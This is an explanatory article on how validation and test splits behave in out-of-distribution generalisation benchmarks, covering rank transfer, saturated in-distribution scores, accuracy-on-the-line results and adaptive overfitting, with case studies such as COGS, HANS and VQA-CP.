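# Validation and test splits for out-of-distribution generalisation benchmarks

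## What do validation and test sets do, and what changes when the test data are shifted?

A machine-learning benchmark consists of a task, a collection of labelled examples and a scoring rule, so that different groups can compare their models under the same conditions. Most benchmarks test a model on examples much like the ones it learned from. Out-of-distribution generalisation benchmarks deliberately use test examples that differ from the training examples. For instance, the test sentences may be longer than any in training, or the test scans may come from a hospital that contributed no training scans. The purpose is to find out whether a model has learned the task or only patterns specific to the training data.

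Whoever builds an out-of-distribution generalisation benchmark has to decide how to divide the data. That decision determines what developers can find out while they are still working and how far anyone can trust the final score.

### Three sets and their jobs

During training, an algorithm adjusts a model's parameters until its outputs fit the labels in the training set. The test set is labelled data that developers use only for the final measurement, after they have made every choice. The validation set, also known as the development set, is data that the model does not train on but that developers consult often as they work.

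Developers use the validation set partly for debugging. If a model does no better than guessing on validation data, there is probably a bug, such as labels attached to the wrong examples. Developers also use the validation set to tune hyperparameters, which are settings that training itself does not adjust, such as the learning rate or the number of layers. They train the same model with several settings and keep the version that scores best. In early stopping, they use the validation score to decide when to end training. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, describe a typical procedure from COGS, a dataset whose task is to translate English sentences into logical formulas: score the model every 500 training steps, and stop after five checks without improvement. Developers also use the validation set to first test whether a new idea beats the old one.

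Apart from the debugging, all of this is model selection. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes model selection as choosing hyperparameters, training checkpoints (saved copies of a model from different stages of training) and variants of the architecture. The paper adds that selection is itself a learning problem, at least as hard as fitting the model. A benchmark therefore needs a test set as well as a validation set. If we pick the model with the highest validation score from fifty equally good ones, its score is partly luck, and we need fresh data to find out how much.

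### Why one shuffle is enough, until there is a shift

In an ordinary benchmark the extra set is easy to come by. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, set out the standard reasoning. Suppose that examples (*x*, *y*), an input and its correct label, come from some unknown distribution *D*. What a developer wants to know about a model *f* is its population loss, the probability of an error on a fresh example:

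*L*<sub>D</sub>(*f*) = P[*f*(*x*) ≠ *y*], for (*x*, *y*) from *D*.

Nobody can compute this, so developers estimate it with *L*<sub>S</sub>(*f*), the fraction of examples in a finite sample *S* that *f* gets wrong. If *S* is a random sample from *D*, and nobody used *S* in building *f*, the estimate differs from the true value only by sampling error. With 10,000 examples, the 95% confidence interval extends at most about one percentage point either way.

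The argument works for any random sample from *D*, so developers can shuffle one collection and split it into training, validation and test sets. The validation set then stands in well for the test set, because it contains different examples of the same kind. Studying it also tells developers little new about the test set, since they have already seen that kind of example in the training data.

In-distribution (ID) data come from the same distribution as the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a systematically different distribution, and the shift is the particular way the two distributions differ. A generalisation split divides a dataset so that the test part is shifted by design. Csordás and colleagues contrast it with the conventional IID ("independent and identically distributed") split.

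Under a shift, the training and test data come from different distributions, and drawing the validation set from either one causes a problem. Validation data from the training distribution may not predict how well a model will do on the shifted test data. Validation data from the test distribution let researchers tune the model to a shift it is supposed to handle without having seen it.

Validation data held out from the training source do not include the shift. Kutlusan and Li (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation*, adapted a pretrained vision model to outline lesions in breast ultrasound images, and varied how much of the model the adaptation could change. Raising this setting from low to high increased the overlap with the correct outlines by 0.046 (on a scale from 0 to 1) on validation images from the training source. On images from two other institutions, the score changed by less than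 0.005. These were single training runs and the validation set held only 54 images, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but a developer watching the validation score would have seen an improvement that did not appear at the other institutions. Early stopping can go wrong in the same way. On COGS, stopping based on in-distribution validation data sometimes ended training before the model had reached half of its eventual accuracy on the shifted test set.

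Tuning on data held out from the test domain is a problem because those data contain the shift. If a developer tunes a model on a few hundred scans from the test hospital, the final score no longer measures how well the model would do at an unseen hospital. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this practice oracle selection and do not accept it as valid benchmarking. They point out that a developer with unrestricted access to the test domain could simply train on it.

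### The main kinds of shift

The simplest shift is to test a model on longer or deeper inputs than it saw in training. SCAN is a dataset of short commands, such as "jump twice", that a model must turn into sequences of actions. In its length split, the training sequences have at most 22 output tokens (the units in which a model writes) and the test sequences have more. Researchers use the term "productivity" for the ability to handle these longer or deeper examples.

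Another split of SCAN tests systematicity, the ability to handle new combinations of known parts. Some commands appear in training only on their own, and the test set combines them with other words. A person who knows "walk twice" and "jump" has no trouble with "jump twice", but a neural network may have a great deal.

A third kind of shift brings in new domains. A domain is a source or condition that groups examples, such as one hospital, one camera or one year. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, give each domain *d* its own distribution *P*<sub>d</sub> and treat the training data as a weighted mixture of these:

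*P*<sup>train</sup> = Σ<sub>d</sub> *q*<sub>d</sub><sup>train</sup> *P*<sub>d</sub>.

When the test data are shifted, they mix domains in different proportions from the training data. If the test domains are absent from the training data, the problem is called domain generalisation. In Camelyon17, for example, a model has to detect tumours in tissue slides from a hospital it wasn't trained on. If the training and test data contain the same domains in different proportions, the problem is called subpopulation shift, and the usual score is accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

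Test data can also be shifted in time. In FMoW, a WILDS dataset of satellite images, the training images date from before 2013, the validation images from 2013 to 2015, and the test images from 2016 or later. The designer could put the validation data between the training and test data because years, like lengths, come in order. Hospitals have no such order, so it is much less clear what a hospital halfway between two others would be.

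The last kind changes the correlation between a cue and the label. In Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in artificial colours, the correlation between colour and label varies across domains. A model that relies on colour can do well in training and then fail when the correlation weakens or reverses. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz single out this dataset among the seven they compare. In the other six, the domain changes how the images look but probably not which label is right for a given image, while in Colored MNIST it also changes the relation between image and label.

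The survey *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) separates covariate shift (the inputs change), label shift (the relation of inputs to labels changes) and full shift (both change). Benchmarks often mix these kinds of shift. FMoW combines later years with uneven coverage of world regions, and SCAN's length split also removes some combinations of commands from training, so a model can fail it for reasons largely unrelated to length.

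### A big drop can be harmless and a small one ruinous

Accuracy usually falls under a shift. For someone choosing between models, though, the size of the fall is the wrong thing to worry about. Take four invented models, with accuracy in per cent on ID validation data and on two different shifted tests:

| Model | ID validation | Test under shift X | Test under shift Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96 | 60 | 89 |
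| B | 95 | 56 | 90 |
| C | 94 | 51 | 91 |
| D | 93 | 47 | 92 |

Shift X lowers the models' scores by 41 points on average, which is a serious problem for anyone who planned to use them, but it does no harm to selection. The developer picks A on the validation data, and A is still the best model available. Shift Y lowers scores by only 4 points on average, but it makes A the worst of the four models, and the developer still picks it.

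Rank transfer is the name for what differs here: how well the order of models on validation data matches their order on test data. Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, measure it with Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Under shift X every *d* is zero and ρ is 1. Under shift Y the differences are 3, 1, 1 and 3, their squares add up to 20, and ρ is −1. A value near zero means that the validation order tells the developer next to nothing about the test order.

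The coefficient can mislead because it summarises the whole ranking. Swapping only A and B would give a ρ of 0.8, and so would swapping only C and D, but a developer who wants the single best model would choose a worse one only in the first case.

Real experiments have produced results like those in both columns of the invented table. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two standard image-recognition datasets, by repeating the original collection process as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14% on ImageNet, but the order of the models hardly changed. The best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2% and from first place to third, while AlexNet, a much older network, dropped from 56.5% to 44.0% and stayed 64th. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an article from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, concludes from results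 like this that benchmarks are good for ranking models, because rankings carry over from one dataset to another and accuracy figures do not.

This seems right for image classification in the 2010s, but it does not extend to every shift. In *Beyond Random Splits*, Chung, Li and colleagues (2026) compared 12 architectures that predict how strongly a drug binds to a protein. The average validation error was 1.299 when they tested on proteins unlike those in training, and 1.321, less than 2% higher, when the drugs were new as well. But the architecture that ranked first on new proteins came last when both were new, and the rank correlation between the two conditions was −0.48. They had trained each architecture separately for each condition, with less data when both were new, so they also cut the new-protein training set to the same size. The reversal did not appear with the smaller set, so the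 amount of data is an unlikely explanation.

Nagarsekar and colleagues found both outcomes in one study. They trained 48 configurations of a simple network per run on several biological tasks. Rank transfer was between 0.44 and 0.77 for properties of molecules, but 0.01 and −0.10 on two protein tasks. Transfer may have been low on the protein tasks because the shift changed which kind of network worked best. In one of them, every protein variant in the test set was fitter than the fittest one in training, so a good model had to extrapolate. The networks that extrapolated best were four times as wide as those that ranked highest on the validation data, and were trained with about twice the learning rate.

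### The designer's dilemma

A benchmark designer therefore wants validation data that rank models in the same order as the test data. To do this, the validation score has to depend on whatever makes the test hard. But developers who use that score to guide development learn what makes the test hard and build that knowledge into their models.

Csordás and colleagues point out that developing a model on the test set risks overfitting to it, while in-distribution (ID) scores may not predict performance on the shifted test set at all. COGS came without a shifted validation set, so they saw no choice but to run their analysis on the test data.

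A leak can reveal details of particular test examples, which leads to adaptive overfitting, the inflation of a test score because earlier test results influenced later design choices. Developers can also learn what the shift is, and this can spoil a benchmark even if no test example leaks. In Rotated MNIST, the domains differ only in the angle of the handwritten digits, so anyone who knows this can add rotated digits to the training data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz prohibit this because the score would then measure the developer's foreknowledge. They do not object to prior knowledge where the domains arise naturally. Someone building a tumour detector who knows that hospitals stain their slides differently should use that knowledge. The harm from a leak therefore depends on what the benchmark is supposed to measure.

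Designers could skip shifted validation data if they knew in advance that ID rankings would carry over to the shifted test data. Hanson and Jha (2026), in *Benchmarking the Domain Gap*, give reason to doubt that they can know this. They trained 11 models on swallowable-camera images from a Norwegian hospital. The ID ranking agreed fairly well with the ranking on German data (ρ = 0.70) but hardly at all with the ranking on a test set from Delhi (ρ = 0.19). Correlations based on only 11 models are unreliable, and even the rankings on the two halves of the Norwegian data correlated at only 0.57. Their logical point still holds, however: a developer can see whether the rankings agree only after scoring the models on the target data, and by then the developer has already received feedback from it.

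Csordás and colleagues propose separate validation and test sets for both the ID and the shifted data, with the shifted test set harder than the shifted validation set. This eases the dilemma if the shifted validation set is a good basis for choosing a model, which it may not be. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025), the shifted validation data consisted of a single held-out combination of factors, and ID accuracy was usually a better basis for the choice. Models chosen by ID accuracy still fell an average of 9.26% short of the best test accuracy reached during training.

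## What can in-distribution accuracy tell a developer once it nears 100%?

On many out-of-distribution benchmarks, every competent model gets nearly every in-distribution (ID) validation example right. The scores are then saturated, and a developer can no longer use them to tell one model from another. Csordás and colleagues found that models with identical saturated scores can differ greatly in accuracy under a distribution shift. They retrained Transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on five datasets where earlier Transformers had generalised badly. Mostly by changing basic settings, they raised accuracy on several of the shifted tests by tens of points, although ID accuracy was at or near 100% for both good and bad configurations.

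### Perfect validation scores, very different models

Csordás and colleagues used three datasets besides SCAN and COGS. In CFQ, a model turns English questions into database queries, and the training and test questions combine the same elements differently. In PCFG, the model carries out operations such as reversing or copying on lists of symbols, with one split for longer sequences and one for new combinations. The Mathematics dataset contains school-level problems in words, and its shifted tests require extrapolation. Csordás and colleagues used two of its topics, one on place value and one on addition and subtraction.

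They compared four architectures. A Universal Transformer reuses the same weights in every layer. A Transformer with relative positions encodes how far apart two words are, where the standard kind encodes each word's place in the sequence. The fourth architecture combines both changes. The last four columns give accuracy on the shifted test:

| Dataset | ID validation | Standard | Universal | Relative positions | Both |
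|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN (longer outputs) | 1.00 for all | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| COGS | 1.00 for all | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Addition and subtraction | 1.00 for all | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Place value | 1.00, but 0.80 for standard | 0.12 | 0.20 | – | 0.75 |

On SCAN, the validation scores alone would have given a developer no reason to prefer the network that solved the shifted test over the one that failed four fifths of it. On place value, ID validation was still useful for spotting a broken run. The standard network averaged 0.80 over five runs with a standard deviation of 0.45, which is what four perfect runs and one complete failure would give.

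Early stopping on a saturated validation score can greatly reduce accuracy on shifted data. Kim and Linzen, who created COGS in 2020, reported 35% accuracy on its shifted test for a Transformer trained with early stopping. Csordás and colleagues changed only one thing in the original code, switching off early stopping, and got 65%. They then scaled the embeddings differently, fixed the learning rate and removed label smoothing (a technique that discourages overconfident predictions), and reached 81%. Switching off early stopping therefore accounted for nearly two thirds of the total gain. Csordás and colleagues attribute a similar gain on PCFG to longer training. With about 237 passes through the data instead of the original 25, accuracy rose from 50% to 65% on longer sequences and from 72% to 87% on new combinations.

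Few developers would think to check embedding scaling. A Transformer represents each word as a vector, called an embedding, and adds a second vector that encodes the word's position. If one kind of vector is much larger than the other, their sum mostly reflects the larger one. Developers usually prevent this by multiplying the word vectors by √*d*, where *d* is the number of dimensions. Csordás and colleagues also tried leaving both vectors unscaled, and dividing the position vectors by √*d* (with a matching change to the initial word vectors).

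| Scaling | COGS, ID | COGS, shifted | PCFG, ID | PCFG, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarge word vectors | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| None | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| Shrink position vectors | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.65 |

All three schemes look perfect on COGS's ID data, though one of them lowers accuracy by 18 points under the shift. On PCFG, the ID scores have a little room to vary, and the worst scheme, which was unstable from run to run, has the lowest ID score. The other two rank in the wrong order, but by margins too small to mean much.

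The original COGS setup was also sensitive to the random seed. When Csordás and colleagues changed the seed in the official code from 1 to 2, accuracy fell to 2.5%. Anyone comparing two ideas with a single run of each could easily have mistaken the effect of the seed for an effect of the idea.

Csordás and colleagues chose settings using the shifted test set itself, so the 81% may be higher than a fresh test would have given. The 65% is less likely to be inflated, because it came from removing one rule rather than searching over settings. The experiments used small networks trained from scratch on each task, with about nine million parameters on COGS.

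### Loss can rise while accuracy improves

Many developers watch the loss instead of the accuracy because it changes smoothly and levels off later. The loss is usually cross-entropy, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct output. On COGS's in-distribution data, the loss fell as accuracy rose, as expected, but on the shifted data for COGS and CFQ, loss and accuracy rose together.

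To find out why, Csordás and colleagues tracked the loss of each test example on one CFQ split. They separated the examples that the network got exactly right at some point in training from those it never got right. Loss on the solved examples fell towards zero. Loss on the unsolved examples kept growing, in some cases to very high values, and this growth outweighed the improvement on the solved ones.

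Average loss can rise even as accuracy improves, as in this invented case of ten examples with one correct answer each. Early in training, the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 on four examples and 0.1 on the other six, and some wrong answer always has a higher probability. Accuracy is zero and the average loss is 1.75. Later, the probabilities are 0.99 on the four and 0.001 on the six, so accuracy is 40% and the average loss is 4.15. A developer who kept the checkpoint with the lower loss would keep the earlier, less accurate one.

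On PCFG, the loss fell, rose and fell again during training (double descent), while accuracy climbed steadily. A rule that stops training when the loss starts to rise would stop far too early. Csordás and colleagues conclude that developers should select models by accuracy even if they have a shifted validation set.

### Models can tie well below 100%

Developers can also have trouble when ID accuracy is well below 100%. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, a pretrained language model, on MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the final classification layer and the order of the training examples. Their ID accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and pairs of copies agreed on an average of 93.1% of the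 labels.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to detect models that use shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This fails on "The doctor visited the lawyer", which does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. On pairs with subject and object swapped like this, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19%. Guessing would give 50%, so even the best copy still relied partly on the shortcut. A developer who chose a copy by its MNLI score could have got one with an accuracy almost anywhere in that range.

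The differences on HANS do not look random. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues (2022) found that the copies that handled word overlap better lie in a separate basin of the loss landscape from those that failed on it, so training had settled on different solutions that happened to score the same on MNLI.

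Small differences in in-distribution accuracy between runs may be almost entirely noise. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 training runs of the smaller version of BERT on a paraphrase task. The top 15% of runs on the validation set scored only 0.09% above average on the test set, even with no deliberate shift between the two sets.

Two models with similarly high in-distribution scores can also differ widely on new data when they use different kinds of input. In Ampe, a Ghanaian game, two players jump and each lands with one leg extended. For *Ampe-DB*, Biney and Aboah (2026) collected 637 clips of 15 players and trained models to recognise which legs the players had chosen. One model used features from the raw video and the other used the positions of the players' joints. On a fixed split, with exact duplicates kept together, they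 scored 0.955 and 0.957 on macro-F1, a measure that gives each class equal weight. On participants absent from training and validation, the video model scored 0.384 and the joint model 0.839.

The video model may have relied on clothing or backgrounds, though Biney and Aboah did not isolate the cause. The result may not apply to video models in general, because only six of the 15 players had clips of every class and could serve as held-out participants, and the video features came from a network that the researchers did not adapt to the game. But it does show how validation scores can mislead a developer. In a simpler two-class version of the task, Biney and Aboah combined the video and joint models and chose the weighting by validation score. For one held-out player, this put all the weight on the video model in all three runs, for a validation gain of 0.026 to 0.039. On that player, the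 video model averaged 0.353 and the joint model 0.917.

### Accuracy on the line

ID accuracy often predicts accuracy under a shift better than these examples suggest. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers, and plotted each model's ID accuracy against its accuracy under a shift. On many shifts the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. *R*², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, was 0.997 for a remake of the CIFAR-10 test set, 0.996 for the ImageNet remake by Recht and colleagues, and 0.984 for the satellite images in FMoW, even though FMoW's test images were taken years after its training images and accuracy was measured only on the region where each model did worst.

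Models were less accurate under the shift than in distribution (ID), but those with higher ID accuracy were reliably more accurate under the shift too. On CIFAR-10 and several other datasets, changing the hyperparameters, training time or amount of training data moved a model along the line relating the two accuracies, not off it. If this holds, it is sensible to use ID data for early stopping and tuning.

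To get straight lines, Miller and colleagues put both accuracies through the probit transform, Φ<sup>−1</sup>, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. They also give a simple model in which the line can be derived. The label *y* is −1 or 1, and the inputs form a Gaussian cloud in *d* dimensions with centre *y*μ and spread σ. The shift moves the centre to *y*(αμ + βΔ), where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and changes the spread to γσ. A linear classifier with weights θ has ID accuracy Φ(*z*), where *z* = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖). Its accuracy under the shift satisfies

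Φ<sup>−1</sup>(acc<sub>OOD</sub>) = (α/γ) *z* + (β/γσ) (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖).

The last factor is the cosine of the angle between the weights and the direction of the shift. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, so this term shrinks roughly as 1/√*d*. That leaves a line with slope α/γ, which is the same for every classifier.

The derivation assumes that Δ is independent of the classifiers. If the shift is along a feature that some classifiers use more than others, the last term differs between them and they no longer fall on a single line.

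Even a perfect line becomes hard to use near saturation. Take an invented one, with a slope of 0.7 and an intercept of −1 on the probit scale:

| ID accuracy | Expected errors on 2,000 ID examples | Accuracy under the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 200 | 46% |
| 99% | 20 | 74% |
| 99.9% | 2 | 88% |
| 99.99% | 0.2 | 95% |

An increase in in-distribution (ID) accuracy from 99.9% to 99.99% corresponds to a seven-point gain under the shift. On 2,000 validation examples, those ID accuracies mean about two errors and usually none, a difference that can easily arise by chance. Something like this may have happened on COGS, where accuracy under the shift kept rising after the ID score had reached its maximum. It cannot explain the results for the BERT copies, whose ID scores were far below 100%.

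Miller and colleagues themselves found exceptions. On Camelyon17, which tests tumour detection on slides from a new hospital, models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95%. When they added plain Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images, *R*² was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images, which fits their theory. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, pretrained models followed a different line from models trained from scratch, so the two groups' ID scores were not comparable.

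### Where better ID accuracy makes things worse

On some shifts, OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found this on Camelyon17 in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They froze all but the last layer of ten pretrained networks and retrained that layer with ten seeds for one to ten passes through the data. For most of the networks, longer training raised ID accuracy slightly but lowered accuracy at a hospital not seen in training.

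They also trained sets of 24 classifiers with a penalty for relying on the same features as one another. Their scores covered a much wider range. Among these classifiers, accuracy at the new hospital rose with ID accuracy up to a point and then fell.

Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed this because of the models they compared. When Teney's group pooled all ten networks and kept only the classifiers trained in the ordinary way for ten passes, the downward trends gave way to a vertical band, with similar ID accuracy but widely varying accuracy under the shift. A large study by Wenzel and colleagues had reported the same pattern on the same data.

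Spurious features explain why OOD accuracy can fall as ID accuracy rises. These are cues that go with the label in the training data but not elsewhere, like the colours in Colored MNIST. Teney and colleagues prove for linear regression that if the noise in a spurious feature changes enough between the two distributions, adding that feature lowers the ID error and raises the OOD error. They expect inverse relations to become more likely as shifts grow, because more of the useful features are then spurious. Under the most extreme shifts, no model transfers at all.

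Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) report in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that label noise combined with irrelevant "nuisance" features can be enough to make the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy negative.

It is unclear how often this matters in practice, as Teney and colleagues acknowledge. On Camelyon17, the decline is easy to see only with the diversified classifiers, which few developers would train. Their results on five other datasets seem more relevant to everyday work, because they used standard training methods and found inverse relations to some extent on four of them. On Waterbirds, where the background misleads a bird classifier, and on WildTime-arXiv, where the shift is over time, stopping at the highest ID accuracy meant giving up accuracy under the shift.

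Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that if a benchmark is meant to test for the danger of spurious features, models that exploit them should do better on ID data and worse under the shift. A tight upward line between ID and shifted accuracy therefore suggests that the shift leaves those features harmless, and that the benchmark does not test what its designers intended. In support, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* reports that the strong positive relation between ID and shifted accuracy is absent where a shift reverses the non-causal correlations in the training data.

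An upward line can also come from averaging over different groups of examples. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard shifted test sets for groups on which higher ID accuracy goes with lower accuracy. Any such search will find some groups by chance, but the groups they found were coherent in content and sometimes made up more than half of the test set, which is hard to explain by chance alone.

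If ID and OOD accuracy are tightly correlated across models, developers can safely work with ID data, but the shifted test then ranks models much as an ordinary test would. A shifted test measures something new when the two are uncorrelated, but ID validation then gives developers little help in improving OOD accuracy. "Misspecified" still seems too harsh a word for a benchmark that records a real change. FMoW measures how well satellite-image classifiers perform as the years pass, and it would be useful to learn that spurious features matter little there.

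### When ID accuracy is worth following

In-distribution accuracy is a reasonable guide to accuracy on a shifted test set if the models' in-distribution scores differ by more than chance, and if the features that make some models better than others still work after the shift. A developer can check for chance differences without shifted data by repeating runs with new seeds and counting errors. If the best models each make only two mistakes on the validation set, that is too few to choose between them.

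Only accuracy on shifted data shows whether the features still work under the shift, and it has to be measured across a range of models, including some with mediocre ID accuracy. Teney and colleagues criticise the paper that introduced Spawrious, a benchmark for spurious correlations, for not covering such a range. The paper reported no correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy under the shift, but it had tuned every method for ID accuracy, and all of them scored 98–99%. A correlation would be very hard to detect when ID scores differ by at most one percentage point.

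## How does development overfit a shifted test set?

Developers who cannot get useful feedback from in-distribution (ID) data will be tempted to get it from the shifted test set. Doing so causes adaptive overfitting, even if they never train on the test examples.

Development can overfit a shifted test set in two ways. Developers fit the sample when they choose designs that happen to do well on the particular examples in the test set. They fit the shift when they choose designs that suit the one difference between training and test data that the benchmark contains. A larger test set reduces fitting to the sample but does not prevent fitting to the shift, because the new examples differ from the training data in the same way as the old ones.

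### The best of many noisy scores

Suppose a developer tries 100 models that are all equally good, each with a true accuracy of 50%, and scores them on 1,000 test examples. Each score is then like the share of heads in 1,000 coin flips, with a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.016,

or about 1.6 percentage points. Most of the scores will be within 3 points of 50%. But the developer reports the highest one, and the highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.5 standard errors above the mean. The winner will look about 4 points better than it is.

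The same calculation for other numbers of models and examples gives these average inflations, in percentage points:

| Test examples | Standard error | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 7.7 | 12.5 | 16.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

Evaluating more models increases the error only slowly. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) gives the general rule that, for *k* models chosen without reference to the *n* test examples, the error is of the order of √(log *k* / *n*).

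Inflation grows much faster if the developer uses earlier scores to build the next model. Suppose the 100 models are guessing the answers to yes/no questions. The developer reverses the answers of every model that scored below 50% and then lets all 100 vote. The models now agree with the test labels about 51.3% of the time on average, and the vote adds up these small advantages. The combined model scores about 60% on the test set, although its true accuracy is still 50%. Mania and colleagues note that a strategy like this can bias the score by as much as √(*k*/*n*).

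Real models are safer to compare than these invented ones because real models tend to make the same mistakes. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet classifiers in pairs. On average, the two models in a pair were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, where independent errors would have given 62%. When models fail on the same examples, a test set tends to score them all too high or all too low, so choosing the best one inflates its score less. If the 100 invented models were correlated to that degree, the best one's score would be about 2.5 points too high instead of 4.

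Luck can inflate the best score much more on a small test. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) recounts a warning from the organisers of the ARC Prize, a competition to solve abstract puzzles, that by 2024 they had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. If 10,000 independent models all had a true accuracy of 50%, the best score on 100 tasks would be about 19 points too high. The real inflation was presumably far smaller, because real entries differ in quality and often resemble one another, but 100 tasks are still very few for so many comparisons.

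### When the design suits the shift

A design that fits the test set's shift is more accurate on the shifted data, and would be just as accurate on a fresh sample with the same shift. But this does not show that it is more accurate under shifts in general.

To see how this differs from luck, suppose that the scores of 100 designs have three independent parts. One is general robustness, which helps under any shift and has a standard deviation of 2 points across designs. Another is how well the design suits this particular shift, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The rest is sampling noise. The developer keeps the design with the highest score, and its average lead over a typical design, in points, comes from:

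| Test examples | General robustness | Suiting this shift | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 5.7 | 1.6 |
| 100,000 | 2.8 | 6.3 | 0.0 |

With 100 times as many examples, none of the lead comes from luck, but more than two thirds of it would still disappear under an unrelated shift.

Ordinary research practice gives developers many chances to fit a shift. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from PACS, a dataset of photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Developers usually train on three of these styles and test on the fourth. One research group developed a method that drops some of a network's features during training, and compared ways of choosing which to drop. Three versions averaged 81.1%, 82.0% and 82.9% accuracy on the left-out styles, against 79.9% without the method, and the group kept the best. No model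 had trained on the style it was tested on, but the group had used accuracy on those styles to choose the design. Mucsányi and colleagues warn that the chosen version may not be the best for other data. They do not test this, so the example shows only how overfitting could arise.

### VQA-CP: a test that random guesses could beat

VQA-CP, a benchmark for visual question answering, provides much stronger evidence. The model gets an image and a question about it, and chooses from more than a thousand possible answers. In datasets for this task, a model can often guess the answer without using the image. For instance, the answer to most questions that begin "Is there a" is "yes".

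Agrawal and colleagues designed VQA-CP (CP stands for "changing priors") in 2018 to penalise such guessing. They re-split an existing dataset, VQA v2. They sorted the questions into 65 types by their first few words, then grouped the examples that shared both a question type and an answer. They assigned these groups at random to training or test, while making sure that most words in the test questions also appeared in training.

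Because the groups moved as a whole, answers that were common in the training set became rare in the test set. If the "yes" answers to one type of question go into the training set, mostly "no" answers are left for the test set. For many question types, the test distribution is roughly the inverse of the training distribution. Anyone who knows how the split works can therefore estimate the test frequencies from the training frequencies without seeing any test examples.

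Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, showed how much this knowledge can raise test scores. They counted how often each answer occurred for each question type in training, then chose answers at random with probabilities inversely proportional to those counts. The method ignores the image and everything in the question after the first few words. On the test set, it answered 83% of yes/no questions and 49% of number questions correctly, versus 73% and 31% for the best published methods in their comparison.

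On 8,000 examples held out from the training data, the inverted guesses scored 55% on yes/no questions and 11% on number questions, while guesses that followed the training frequencies scored 70% and 33%. The inverted guesses also got almost none of the remaining questions right, such as those asking for an object or a colour, because those have too many possible answers. Teney, Kafle and colleagues applied a similar trick to a trained model, replacing its top-ranked answer to every question with its second-ranked one. Accuracy on yes/no test questions rose from 43% to 82%, while overall ID accuracy fell from 65% to 31%.

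Developers who follow the test score could arrive at a method similar to random guessing, which nobody would publish as progress. VQA-CP came with a training set and a test set but no validation set, and many researchers tuned their methods on the test set. Some recognised the problem but defended the practice by pointing out that no shifted validation set existed. Others held out part of the training data, which they found adequate for tuning or early stopping, although it could not predict accuracy on the shifted test.

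Teney, Kafle and colleagues reproduced the effect of tuning on the test set with a regulariser, an extra term in the training objective. They paired copies of the training questions with random images and penalised the model for giving the right answer to them, since it had no evidence for that answer. The purpose is to discourage guessing from the question alone. A developer has to decide how heavily to weight this penalty:

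| Weight of the penalty | ID validation | Test, all questions | Test, yes/no | Test, number | Test, other | Retrained on VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.7 | 38.8 | 43.0 | 12.2 | 44.0 | 59.9 |
| 5 | 59.3 | 51.2 | 75.1 | 24.3 | 46.0 | 59.2 |
| 12 | 54.2 | 55.4 | 83.9 | 41.6 | 44.2 | 57.2 |

A developer who looks only at overall test accuracy will choose a weight of 12, which beats 52.0%, the best published result in the comparison. Raising the weight from 5 to 12 improves accuracy only on yes/no and number questions, where avoiding the common training answers helps, and lowers it on the other questions and on ID data. Tuning on the test score leads to a model that exploits the test set's inverted answer frequencies, even if the developer doesn't know they are inverted.

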